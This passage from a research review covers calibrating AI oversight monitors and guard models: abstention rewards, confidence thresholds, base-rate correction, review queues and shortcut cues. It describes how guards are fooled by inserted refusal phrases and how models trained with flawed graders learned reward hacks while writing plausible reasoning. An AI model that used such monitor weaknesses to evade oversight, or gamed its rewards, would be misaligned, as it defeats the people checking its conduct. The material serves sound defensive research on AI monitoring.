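Neither repair would teach a monitor when to escalate. If a monitor guesses at random between two verdicts, at least one of eight judgments will be right more than 99% of the time, so KARL would treat almost every transcript as answerable. If the monitor always calls deletions benign, KARL gives abstention −1 on the seventy harmless deletions and 1 on the thirty harmful ones, an average of −0.4. TIAR's adjustment has the same average. Both methods therefore push the monitor towards answering "benign" on deletions, however much harm a miss would do.

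TruthRL's published successes are consistent with the collapse theory. Che and colleagues point out that turning every penalty into 1 changes nothing when the penalty L is already 1, and that TruthRL's training data may have been easy enough that answering everything earned more reward than abstaining.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

A fixed penalty for wrong answers trains a model to use one confidence threshold. A developer could instead state the threshold t in the prompt, vary it during training, and set the reward for a wrong answer to −t/(1 − t), so that answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above t. Teams that weigh errors differently could then use the same monitor.

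When Wu and colleagues tried this on mathematics with GRPO, the model didn't adjust to the threshold. It also refused too often even at t = 0, where it should always answer. They blamed the noise from training on many thresholds at once.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) reproduced the failure and found a more specific cause. Most groups contained only one or two different rewards. If all the rewards in a group are the same, there is nothing to learn from it. If there are two different rewards, standardisation removes the size of the penalty, which is how the threshold affects the reward.

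The RLEC method drops the division by the standard deviation. The penalty for a wrong answer at t = 0.9 is then nine times the reward for a right one, and such large penalties can dominate training. RLEC therefore gradually shrinks all rewards at high thresholds during training. By the end, a right answer at t = 0.9 earns 0.1 and a wrong one −0.9, which leaves the break-even point unchanged.

Averaged over eight benchmarks, Qwen3-4B's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% as the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When He and colleagues put standardisation back, the model's behaviour again did not vary with the target. The same happened when they used the fully shrunken rewards from the start.

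RLEC shows that a model can learn to respond to a threshold but still miss it. At the 0.9 target, average accuracy was below 90%. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions the model mostly couldn't answer, accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points.

Stating the threshold to a model without training it works poorly, at least for small models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 open checkpoints with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 points. A developer who looked only at the abstention rate at 0.75 might wrongly conclude that the models were following the threshold.

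Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain this. Moon also gave the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked them whether to give that answer. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. A monitor could likewise estimate correctly that a deletion has a 30% chance of being misbehaviour and still fail to take into account how bad the team considers each kind of mistake.

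### Learned abstention or a threshold applied afterwards?

Che and colleagues recommend taking abstention out of training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and it earns a proper score for the confidence plus a bonus for right answers. A program applies the abstention threshold only when the model is in use. Because the model always answers during training, the training signal for its confidence doesn't fade as it would if the model rarely answered.

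On the mix of questions that had led the 1.5-billion-parameter model to stop answering, this approach raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. Che and colleagues used a linear layer to read confidence from the model's internal state, so these runs didn't test a score written by the model.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches with Qwen3-14B on factual questions. They ran four versions of reinforcement learning three times each, varying the group size, the number of thresholds per question and whether the penalty followed the stated threshold. None of the three changes consistently improved the results. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only about two percentage points, even when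 the penalty followed it.

These twelve runs didn't use standardisation, so removing it isn't enough to make a model follow a threshold. Each run also had only 504 training questions, compared with 30,000 for RLEC.

The alternative left the answering model unchanged. Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector with log-loss to predict whether each answer was right, calibrated it on 500 labelled answers and applied the threshold to its probability. Since it judges another model's output, it resembles a monitor. The baseline applied the same threshold to the original model's calibrated confidence:

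| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA error rate | TriviaQA score | Natural Questions score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Original model's confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |

The score is the average reward, and always abstaining earns 0. The selector answered more TriviaQA questions than the baseline and made fewer errors. It also trained faster, taking 1.9 hours for three runs, against 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs. On Natural Questions, which the selector hadn't trained on, every method did worse than always abstaining.

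Zhang and colleagues asked why learned abstention sometimes looks better than a confidence threshold. They compared TruthRL with thresholds applied to the untrained model, set so that both methods answered the same share of questions. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the untrained model had got 84.3% wrong, compared with 84.6% of those declined using a threshold on the best of three confidence measures. TruthRL still made fewer errors overall because training had also improved its answers.

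They then trained models only for accuracy and afterwards applied a threshold using a small classifier that read the model's internal state. At matched coverage, this method had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons. Training models to abstain added little to accuracy training and a good confidence measure.

The strongest evidence for learned abstention comes from He and colleagues' comparison of RLEC with RLCR plus a threshold. Averaged over all targets and questions, RLCR scored higher with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214), but RLEC scored higher with the 30-billion-parameter one (0.261 against 0.236). The larger RLEC model could also become more cautious than RLCR, whose confidence scores were all multiples of 0.1. But the larger models had similar error rates at equal coverage, so much of RLEC's advantage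 may come from choosing a better coverage for each target. Recalibrating the confidence scores and making them finer might achieve the same thing.

Applying the threshold after the monitor has run also has a practical advantage. A team can apply a new threshold to old transcripts without running the monitor again, whereas a monitor given its threshold in the prompt has to judge every transcript again.

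The costs at the start of this section require two cut-offs, 0.05 and 0.5. A program can pass transcripts that score below 0.05, escalate those in between and flag the rest. The total cost is then the sum of two thresholded losses:

| Cut-off | Loss for misbehaviour scoring below it | Loss for a benign transcript scoring above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a guilty transcript scores 0.02, it falls below both cut-offs and the monitor loses 10, the penalty for a miss. If a harmless one scores 0.30, the monitor loses 0.5, the penalty for a review. Like any thresholded reward, this sum doesn't change as the score moves between cut-offs, so a developer would add it to the Brier reward to train the suspicion score. The monitor never chooses whether to escalate, so the collapse into never escalating can't happen in the same way.

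The weak point is calibration, especially near the lower cut-off. Moon found that a threshold on confidence worked well at 0.5 when the calibration data matched the test questions. When it was calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, it did worse at 0.75 than telling the model that it could abstain. For a monitor, the 5% label error rate considered earlier raises the score of a routine edit to 0.068, just above the lower cut-off, so every routine edit would go to a reviewer, at a cost of 0.50 each instead of 0.20.

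## How much does deferral help when misbehaviour is rare?

Most tests of deferral use data in which a large share of cases, often half, are harmful. On such data, deferring the least certain cases helps guard and moderation models a lot. In daily use, a monitor may encounter misbehaviour in only one transcript in a thousand, and then nearly all of its uncertain cases are harmless.

### What guards gain on benchmarks

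ResponseGuard, the label-only guard from *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, reads a request, an answer and sometimes an image, and gives the probability that the answer is harmful. It was wrong on 17.2% of cases when it decided every case. When it deferred the half it was least confident about, it was wrong on 5.5% of the rest. The deferred half therefore contained about 84% of its errors, and a reviewer would find one error in every three or four deferred cases. Deferral cut the error rate from 15.3% to 4.1% on text and from 20.1% to 8.4% on images. The paper calls the training loss a "binary objective", which probably means log-loss.

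A guard doesn't need special training to benefit. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. Hu took each model's confidence from the probability of its decision token, and no scoring rule had trained that confidence for this task. The table shows the error rate on the cases each model kept:

| Model | ECE | Keeps all | Keeps 80% | Keeps 50% |
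|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

Deferring a random half of the cases would not change the error rate, so the "keeps all" column is also the random baseline. Every model's error rate was 7 to 14 percentage points below that baseline.

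Calibration didn't predict which models gained from deferring. OLMo had almost the same ECE as the largest Qwen model but was still wrong on a quarter of the half of cases it was most confident about. Hu rescaled each model's confidence with a single fitted number (temperature scaling). This cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but left the error rates in the table unchanged, because it doesn't change how the cases rank by confidence.

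### When the cut-off meets unfamiliar cases

A team that uses a fixed confidence cut-off, instead of passing on a fixed share of cases, needs a given score to mean the same thing when the cases change.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UNIGUARD* on a small guard with 0.6 billion parameters. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, answers, conversations and agent transcripts. They then trained two versions of the guard, both with log-loss and a contrastive loss, which encourages similar representations of the same case in every format. One version also had a calibration loss, which compares the guard's confidence in its verdict with the average probability it gives the right label when the same case appears in other formats. This loss penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence.

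For each version, Pham and colleagues chose a cut-off on familiar data that let the guard decide at least 80% of cases. They then applied the same cut-off to three unfamiliar benchmarks, including the agent transcripts of ATBench. The table shows coverage, followed by F1 on the cases the guard decided. F1 combines the share of unsafe cases the guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

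| Benchmark | Without calibration loss | With calibration loss |
|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34.1% / 87.5 | 73.3% / 75.0 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 41.9% / 79.9 | 78.4% / 67.2 |
| DynaBench | 40.7% / 85.4 | 75.9% / 82.3 |

When deferral is allowed, the version without the calibration loss has the higher F1, but it defers on about 60% of the cases. When both versions had to decide every case in ATBench, their F1 scores were nearly equal, at 66.0 and 66.4. The version without the calibration loss may have needed a very high cut-off because it was very confident on familiar data. A small drop in confidence on new formats would then push most cases below that cut-off. The comparison doesn't show which version ranks cases better, because the two decided different shares of them.

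With log-loss alone, the guard had an ECE of 0.386 on ATBench. Adding the contrastive loss lowered it to 0.264, and then adding the calibration loss lowered it to 0.079. But the calibration loss isn't a proper score. Suppose the guard gives every version of a deletion a score of 0.30. If the deletion was harmless, the guard's confidence of 0.70 matches the probability it gave the right label, so there is no penalty. If it was misbehaviour, the guard gave the right label only 0.30, so the loss pulls its confidence down. The guard therefore does best with a score somewhat above 0.30. This bias can help a guard that would otherwise be overconfident, but it could distort the scores of other guards.

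A second model can also decide which of a guard's verdicts to keep and which to defer. *CorrectGuard* uses a model that reads the guard's input and verdict and estimates the probability that the verdict is right. The researchers trained it on twelve datasets and tested it on a thirteenth, repeating this for each dataset and for three guards. The guards alone were wrong on 33% to 44% of the pooled cases. With the best second model for each guard, a team could keep 24% to 36% of the verdicts at an error rate of 10%, or 38% to 52% at 15%. CARE improved this same measure, coverage at a fixed error rate, in question answering.

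The researchers took these figures from labelled test data. A team without labels could easily pick the wrong cut-off, because the second models were poorly calibrated on the unseen datasets. This was true even of the small classifiers that the researchers trained with log-loss, which is a proper score.

Confidence can also be nearly useless for deferral. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) compared Jev and Laya, two models that return a choice and a confidence without writing any text. On 3,689 posts from the social network Bluesky, Jev was right 86.7% of the time. Its confidence was at least 0.8 on 71.9% of the posts, and it was right on 94.3% of those. Laya was right on 66.0% of all posts but on only 63.4% of those where its confidence was at least 0.8, so deferring the rest would have made its remaining verdicts slightly less accurate. On Reddit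 comments, where the models had to name the broken rule, Jev reached a confidence of 0.8 on 45% of cases and Laya on 2%. The paper tested both as finished models, so the results don't show whether a proper score explains the difference.

### What a score of 0.9 means at another base rate

A change in the base rate, the share of transcripts that contain misbehaviour, can make a monitor's scores wrong in deployment, even if it ranks cases well and is given only familiar kinds of transcript.

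Suppose a developer trains a monitor on equal numbers of misbehaving and benign transcripts, and the monitor is perfectly calibrated on them. Of the transcripts that score 0.9, nine in ten are misbehaving. Because the two classes are the same size, a misbehaving transcript is nine times as likely as a benign one to get that score. Now suppose that in deployment one transcript in 1,000 is misbehaving, or one for every 999 benign. Among transcripts that score 0.9, the odds of misbehaviour are then 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%.

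In general, let s be the score, b the base rate in use and b₀ the share of misbehaviour in training. Then

odds in use = s/(1 − s) × b/(1 − b) ÷ b₀/(1 − b₀),

and the corrected probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds. With half-and-half training data, the last ratio is 1. The table converts scores from such data:

| Score | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
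| 0.9 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

A monitor trained with a proper score still needs this correction, and temperature scaling can't provide it. Temperature scaling multiplies the log odds by a positive constant, so a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 and a score of 0.9 never drops below 0.5. The base-rate correction adds a constant to the log odds, here −6.9. A two-parameter rescaling that both multiplies and adds, like the one Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted to their judge, can include that constant.

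The table is also relevant to the choice of reward. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a score of 0.99 on the training mix corresponds to a 9% probability of misbehaviour, and a score of 0.999 to 50%. If the true probability on the training mix is 0.999, writing 0.99 adds only 0.00008 to the expected Brier loss but 0.0067 to the expected log-loss. Log-loss therefore gives the monitor a much stronger incentive to learn the difference, unless the developer clips scores at 0.01 and 0.99. A monitor that writes whole percentages can't give a score of 0.999.

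### The queue for 100,000 transcripts

An invented monitor shows what the correction does to a team's workload. On a test set of 1,000 misbehaving and 1,000 benign transcripts, it uses four scores and is perfectly calibrated. The last three columns show the same monitor on 100,000 transcripts from real use, 100 of them misbehaviour:

| Score | Test set: misbehaving / benign | In use: misbehaving | In use: benign | In use: share misbehaving |
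|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 792 / 8 | 79 | 799 | 9.0% |
| 0.9 | 180 / 20 | 18 | 1,998 | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 20 / 180 | 2 | 17,982 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 8 / 792 | 1 | 79,121 | 0.001% |

ECE barely reflects the problem. In use it would be 0.05, lower than most of the figures for trained models in the earlier experiments, even though only 9% of transcripts scored 0.99 would now involve misbehaviour. This is because ECE averages over all transcripts, and most are benign and score 0.01, where the gap between the score and the actual rate of misbehaviour is small.

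With the costs used earlier (10 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review), the team should pass transcripts below 0.05, flag those above 0.5 and review the rest. Applying those cut-offs to the raw scores and to the corrected ones gives very different queues:

| | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged without review | 2,894 | 0 |
| Sent to a reviewer | 17,984 | 878 |
| Misbehaviour passed as benign | 1 | 21 |
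| Total cost | 11,797 | 647 |

At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 1,500 hours with the raw scores and 73 hours with the corrected ones. With the raw scores, the monitor flags the most suspicious transcripts without a review, and 97% of those flags are wrong. Reviewers instead read 17,984 transcripts that scored 0.1 and find two cases of misbehaviour. Without a monitor, the total penalty would be 1,000, for the hundred misses.

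The correction lets more misbehaviour through because, at these costs, reviewing the transcripts that score 0.9 costs more than passing them. Reviewing all 2,016 would cost 1,008 and prevent 18 misses, which would cost 180 in total. The reviews would be worth it if each miss cost more than about 56. A miss that lets an agent steal credentials may well cost that much, and the team can use the corrected scores to decide when to review more transcripts.

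For a team that can read only the 878 most suspicious transcripts, the correction changes nothing, because it leaves the order alone.

### A lower error rate can be the wrong goal

The guard experiments measured deferral by the error rate on the cases a model keeps. Suppose the invented monitor defers on the 20% of cases it is least confident about, those with raw scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Its error rate then falls from 2.8% to 1.0% both on the balanced test set and in use, so the change in base rate does not seem to reduce the benefit.

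But reviewers now read 20,000 transcripts, and 1,998 of the 2,000 errors they correct are false alarms. A monitor that labelled every transcript benign would have an error rate of 0.1%. When misbehaviour is rare, a team learns more from how many cases it finds per hundred reviews, and how many it misses, than from the error rate.

The same problem affects the choice of guard. Hu calculates the expected loss from false alarms and misses at different base rates. If both errors count equally, OLMo has the lowest expected loss of Hu's general-purpose models when at most 5% of content is harmful. It misses 54% of harmful items, but its total loss is low because it raises few false alarms.

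Hu's error rates for dedicated guards show that the better guard can depend on how rare harmful items are. WildGuard wrongly flags 13.1% of benign items and misses 10.9% of harmful ones, while ShieldGemma wrongly flags 3.8% and misses 50.2%. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 10, WildGuard's total is about a quarter of ShieldGemma's when half the items are harmful. When one item in 1,000 is harmful, ShieldGemma's total is about a third of WildGuard's, at 43 per thousand items against 132. Using no guard would give a total of 10. For any of the four guards that Hu tested to be better than no guard when used without review, a miss would have to count at least 73 times as much as a false alarm. This assumes that the guards' error rates carry over to ordinary traffic, which is probably too pessimistic, since benchmark builders often pick benign items that look harmful.

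### What the correction needs to know

The formula needs the base rate, which is hard to measure when misbehaviour is rare. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts has a 37% chance of containing no misbehaviour. Small errors in the estimate can also matter. At a base rate of 1 in 2,000, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a 4.7% chance of misbehaviour, which is just below the cut-off for review, so all 878 cases would drop out of the review queue.

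The formula also assumes that benign and misbehaving transcripts each look the same in training as in use. Training sets like StepGuard's contain benign transcripts that resemble unsafe ones, while most real transcripts are routine. Suppose only 0.1% of real benign transcripts score 0.99, compared with 0.8% on the test set. About 44% of the transcripts with that score would then contain misbehaviour, but the formula would still give 9%.

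Labelling errors cause the opposite problem. If reviewers mislabel 5% of the training transcripts in each direction, a monitor trained with a proper scoring rule learns to score even unmistakable misbehaviour no higher than 0.95. The base-rate correction lowers that score to 0.019, so the monitor never sends a transcript for review. A developer therefore has to remove the effect of labelling errors before correcting for the base rate.

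A team can check the result by reviewing random transcripts from each range of scores. Reviewing a hundred transcripts that scored 0.99 would be enough to tell a misbehaviour rate of 9% from one of 44%. The lowest range is much harder to check, because the invented monitor gives a score of 0.01 to about 79,000 transcripts, and only one of them is misbehaviour.

### How cases reach people in practice

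OpenAI keeps the human queue short by putting automated steps in front of it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In an illustrative example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside a restricted environment and need no approval. A separate agent reviews the other 720 and denies seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stops to ask the user after the other three. Without the reviewing agent, all 720 would have interrupted the user. But no person checks the 713 approvals as they happen, so mistaken approvals can't be counted from the queue. For its internal monitoring, OpenAI lists audits of current traffic as a separate check from the automated layers that precede human response. Similar audits could count the mistaken approvals.

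Each layer also changes the base rate for the next. If the invented monitor sends on only the 878 transcripts that score 0.99, 9% of the transcripts the second monitor sees contain misbehaviour, instead of 0.1%. A score of 0.9 from a second monitor trained on half-and-half data then means about a 47% chance of misbehaviour, instead of 0.9%. That figure assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If both mistake the same harmless deletions for misbehaviour, the second score adds little evidence, and the true probability stays much closer to 9%.

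## Do calibrated rewards stop a monitor from guessing on superficial cues?

Proper scores don't stop a monitor from relying on superficial cues. They discourage it from guessing when it has no evidence, but they reward it for using any feature that predicts the label in the training data, even one that has nothing to do with misbehaviour. Two monitors trained on the same transcripts can still learn the same superficial cue and make the same mistakes.

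### Guessing without evidence

Suppose half the training transcripts show misbehaviour and a monitor has no way to tell which. Under a right-or-wrong reward, always answering "misbehaviour" with full confidence does as well on average as any other guess. Under the Brier reward, the monitor has an expected loss of 0.25 if it reports its true estimate of 0.5, and 0.41 if it reports 0.9.

Monitors without such training rarely report that evidence is missing. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) uses transcripts that provably lack the deciding evidence. In each one, a user asks an assistant for a personal detail, and the assistant states a value that belongs either to that user or to somebody else. Both values come at random from the same short list, so nothing in the transcript shows whose it is. Nine models acted as monitors and could answer that they were unable to verify the case, but on average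 they did so only 12.6% of the time. Otherwise, they mostly defaulted to approving or to blocking. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the harmless transcripts.

All nine are older models, and none were trained for this task, so the results show the habit that a reward would have to change. A Brier reward would push every score on these transcripts towards 0.5, but only if the developer includes such transcripts in the training set, with labels from somebody who knows whose data the assistant revealed.

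Without this kind of training, the confidence that models state may also reflect their willingness to commit to an answer more than whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. Each model then decided separately whether to give its answer to a user or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted correctness, with an average gap in AUROC of 0.16. Calibrated probabilities of the answer's words showed no such gap.

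For the four models that didn't reason first, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that those word probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision to abstain (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). The case against stated confidence is weaker for reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than the word probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. An untrained suspicion score may therefore partly measure the monitor's tendency to commit to a verdict rather than abstain. Training with a proper scoring rule at least ties the suspicion score to the label.

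### A cue that matches the label 90% of the time

Suppose half the transcripts in a training set show misbehaviour, and most of those come from an agent that puts a timestamp before each command. The timestamp appears in 90% of the transcripts with misbehaviour and 10% of the benign ones. A monitor that looks only at the timestamp gets the highest average reward by giving a suspicion score of 0.9 when it is present and 0.1 when it is absent.

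This monitor is perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC is 0.90 and its Brier loss is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. A developer who tests it on transcripts from the same source will see nothing wrong.

In use, the monitor watches other agents, whose timestamps have nothing to do with misbehaviour. If half of the transcripts are still misbehaviour, the Brier loss rises to 0.41. A monitor that followed the timestamp and always wrote 0 or 1 would have a loss of 0.50, so calibration has softened the mistakes a little. But a monitor that wrote 0.5 every time would have a loss of only 0.25. (RLCR's higher calibration error on unfamiliar tasks is compatible with learned cues, though it could have other causes.)

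Abstention offers little protection. If the monitor abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.8, it never abstains, because its confidence is always 0.9. With the review costs used earlier, it would instead flag every transcript that has a timestamp and send all the others to a reviewer.

Now suppose the transcripts also contain real evidence, which takes careful reading and points to the right label 97% of the time. The table gives the Brier loss of five monitors when the timestamp works as in training, when it is uninformative, and when it is reversed, so that it points to the wrong label 90% of the time:

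| Monitor | As in training | Uninformative | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp only, always 0 or 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Timestamp only, calibrated | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Evidence only, calibrated | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Evidence and timestamp, calibrated | 0.024 | 0.047 | 0.070 |

The last row assumes that the timestamp and the evidence mislead independently of each other.

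### How much a monitor gains from reading further

A monitor that has learned the timestamp still earns more if it learns the evidence. How much more depends on the reward:

| Step | Binary correctness | Brier | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no information to the timestamp | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| From the timestamp to the evidence | 0.07 | 0.061 | 0.19 |
| From the evidence to both | 0 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

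Comparing rows within a column is safer than comparing across columns, because the columns use different scales. A developer could double any of these rewards without changing which monitor earns the most, so the 0.19 under log-loss doesn't show that it gives almost three times the incentive of binary correctness. Under binary correctness, moving from the timestamp to the evidence adds 18% to the gain from the timestamp. It adds 38% under Brier and 52% under log-loss. By that measure, proper scores give a monitor more incentive to keep learning after it has found the cue.

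Calibrated rewards also give the monitor a reason to keep using the cue. Under binary correctness, a monitor that has learned the evidence gains nothing from the timestamp, because its verdict follows the evidence. Under a proper score, the timestamp still improves the monitor's probability estimate. If the evidence points to "benign" but the timestamp is present, the best suspicion score to report is 0.22 instead of 0.03. Once the timestamp becomes uninformative, the earlier cut-offs would send about half of all harmless transcripts to reviewers.

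Even when a larger gain is possible, training may not find it. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how this happens in ordinary classifiers. They use the cue to fit most examples confidently, so the loss on those examples flattens out and leaves little gradient for learning the real features. The classifiers then memorise the few examples where the cue fails.

With GRPO and a right-or-wrong reward, if all eight judgments of a transcript follow the timestamp, they earn the same reward and there is no training signal, even when the timestamp is misleading. With a proper scoring rule, the eight numbers the monitor writes usually differ a little, so some signal remains. But that signal only adjusts the number unless at least one judgment used the evidence.

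### Log-loss has not kept cues out

Guard models can be trained on data in which a cue matches the label almost perfectly. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined WildGuardMix, a public training set for guards that judge a model's answers. All 10,651 of its refusals of harmful requests are labelled "unharmful". An answer can contain a refusal phrase and still give harmful content, but this training set has no examples of such answers.

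Guards usually learn by supervised fine-tuning with log-loss, which on this data favours a score near 0 for any refusal of a harmful request. To test for the cue, Feng and colleagues added a refusal phrase to harmful answers without changing anything else, and compared the effect with that of neutral phrases. The table shows the share of harmful answers that a guard first flagged and then passed after at least one of three added phrases:

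| Guard | Training data | Refusal phrases | Neutral phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis 2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis 2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard had caught 67.4% of the harmful answers before the change, so the phrases cut its catches by more than half. Only 0.6% of refusals in GR-Train are labelled harmful, so the cue is nearly as strong there. Aegis 2 includes 5,200 extra safe answers that use other approaches as well as refusing, such as explaining the harm or offering different help. That variety probably explains much of the difference, although the guards differ in other ways too. Smaller guards were generally more susceptible than larger ones from the same family.

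None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the reward, because no guard had a counterpart trained on the same data with a right-or-wrong reward. But they do show that log-loss isn't enough to keep a guard from relying on a cue.

Reward models give similar evidence. A reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and its standard training loss, Bradley–Terry, is log-loss on that prediction. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, found that the scores of a model trained this way correlated strongly with an answer's length, and to a lesser degree with its tone and with flattery. Adding penalties for following these features brought the correlations close to zero. The penalized model scored 87.8 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for a standard model built on the same base.

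The same penalty could distort a monitor's suspicion score. If misbehaving transcripts really are longer, honest scores will correlate with length, and penalizing that correlation pushes the monitor away from honest scores. The penalty also works only for features the developer has thought to list.

### When reinforcement learning picks up a cue

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how strong a cue has to be before an agent learns it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The agent could search the web or run Python code, and it earned one point for a right answer. They added an irrelevant formatting instruction to the factual questions, where searching helps. After training, they gave the agent the same mathematics problems with and without the instruction and compared how often it searched.

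In further runs they varied the cue's strength, meaning the share of training questions with the instruction that went with the search tool:

| Cue strength | Extra searches on mathematics, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 |
| 90% | 12.1 |
| 80% | 11.7 |
| 70% | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.1 |

The effect seems to start between 70% and 80%. That range comes from one cue and a single short run at each strength, so it may not hold elsewhere. The type of cue also mattered. A tag that resembled a web index entry raised the search rate on easier mathematics problems from 0.9% to 40.1%, while tags that resembled code had little effect when paired with the same factual questions.

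The agent picked up cues only for the tool it had learned to use well. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but barely changed on mathematics, and it formed no comparable habit around Python. If monitors behave the same way, a monitor could start relying on a cue just as its accuracy is improving.

The extra searches fell to 0.3 percentage points or less, with no loss of accuracy, when the agent lost 0.5 points for each tool call that a judge model considered unnecessary for the question. This worked because the penalty applied to the decision that the cue had distorted. A reward for the final answer would rarely discourage the extra searches, since an agent can search needlessly, ignore the results and still answer correctly. A monitor can likewise reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and a proper scoring rule applied to its suspicion score doesn't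 measure the quality of that reason.

### A learned shortcut is hard to see from outside

In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models sound less certain when they rely on a shortcut, as a developer might hope a monitor would. They trained small models with GRPO in two deliberately flawed settings. In one, the index number of each mathematics question was its answer. In the other, the grading program also accepted any number divisible by 5. The models learned to exploit both flaws while still writing plausible reasoning.

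On mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B's stated confidence was slightly worse than chance at distinguishing shortcut answers from honest ones, with AUROCs of 0.41 and 0.48 in the two settings. A measure of how far the model's probabilities had settled on an answer during its reasoning reached 0.87 and 0.90, because they settled early when the model used a shortcut. GPT-4o, which looked for problems in the written reasoning, performed worst of the detection methods that Zhang and colleagues compared.

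A developer could apply the same idea to a monitor by interrupting its reasoning and reading the score it would give at that point. A score that settles before the monitor has discussed any of the agent's actions would be a warning sign. But a token upload would also justify an early, confident score, so the developer should compare cases of similar difficulty. These models were all trained on right-or-wrong rewards, so the results don't show whether a proper score would make stated confidence more revealing. It may not, because a monitor with a reliable shortcut is right to be confident on its training data.

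### Paired transcripts

The most direct remedy is to make the cue useless during training. For each transcript, a program makes a copy with the same label that differs only in the cue. If the cue is a timestamp, the program adds one where it is missing and removes it where it is present. The timestamp then matches the label exactly half the time, so a monitor that relies on it can do no better than to give a suspicion score of 0.5.

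Copying only some of the transcripts weakens the cue but doesn't remove it. If a developer copies a random third of them with the timestamp switched, the timestamp matches the label 70% of the time instead of 90%. Yang and colleagues saw almost no effect from a cue of that strength, but a proper score would still reward a monitor for using it, since doing so lowers the Brier loss from 0.25 to 0.21. It is therefore better to copy all of the transcripts.

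A designer can also penalize the squared difference between the two suspicion scores in a pair. With complete pairing, the honest score is the same for both copies, so reporting it brings no penalty and the total reward stays strictly proper. The correlation penalty for reward models doesn't have this property.

The developer has to be sure that the feature is superficial. Whether an agent misbehaved doesn't depend on timestamps in the log, but it does depend on whether the user asked for a deletion. Pairs that treat the user's permission as a superficial cue would teach the monitor to ignore it. Zheng and colleagues' safe transcripts, which share an opening with the unsafe ones, do the opposite by changing the agent's conduct and keeping the context the same.

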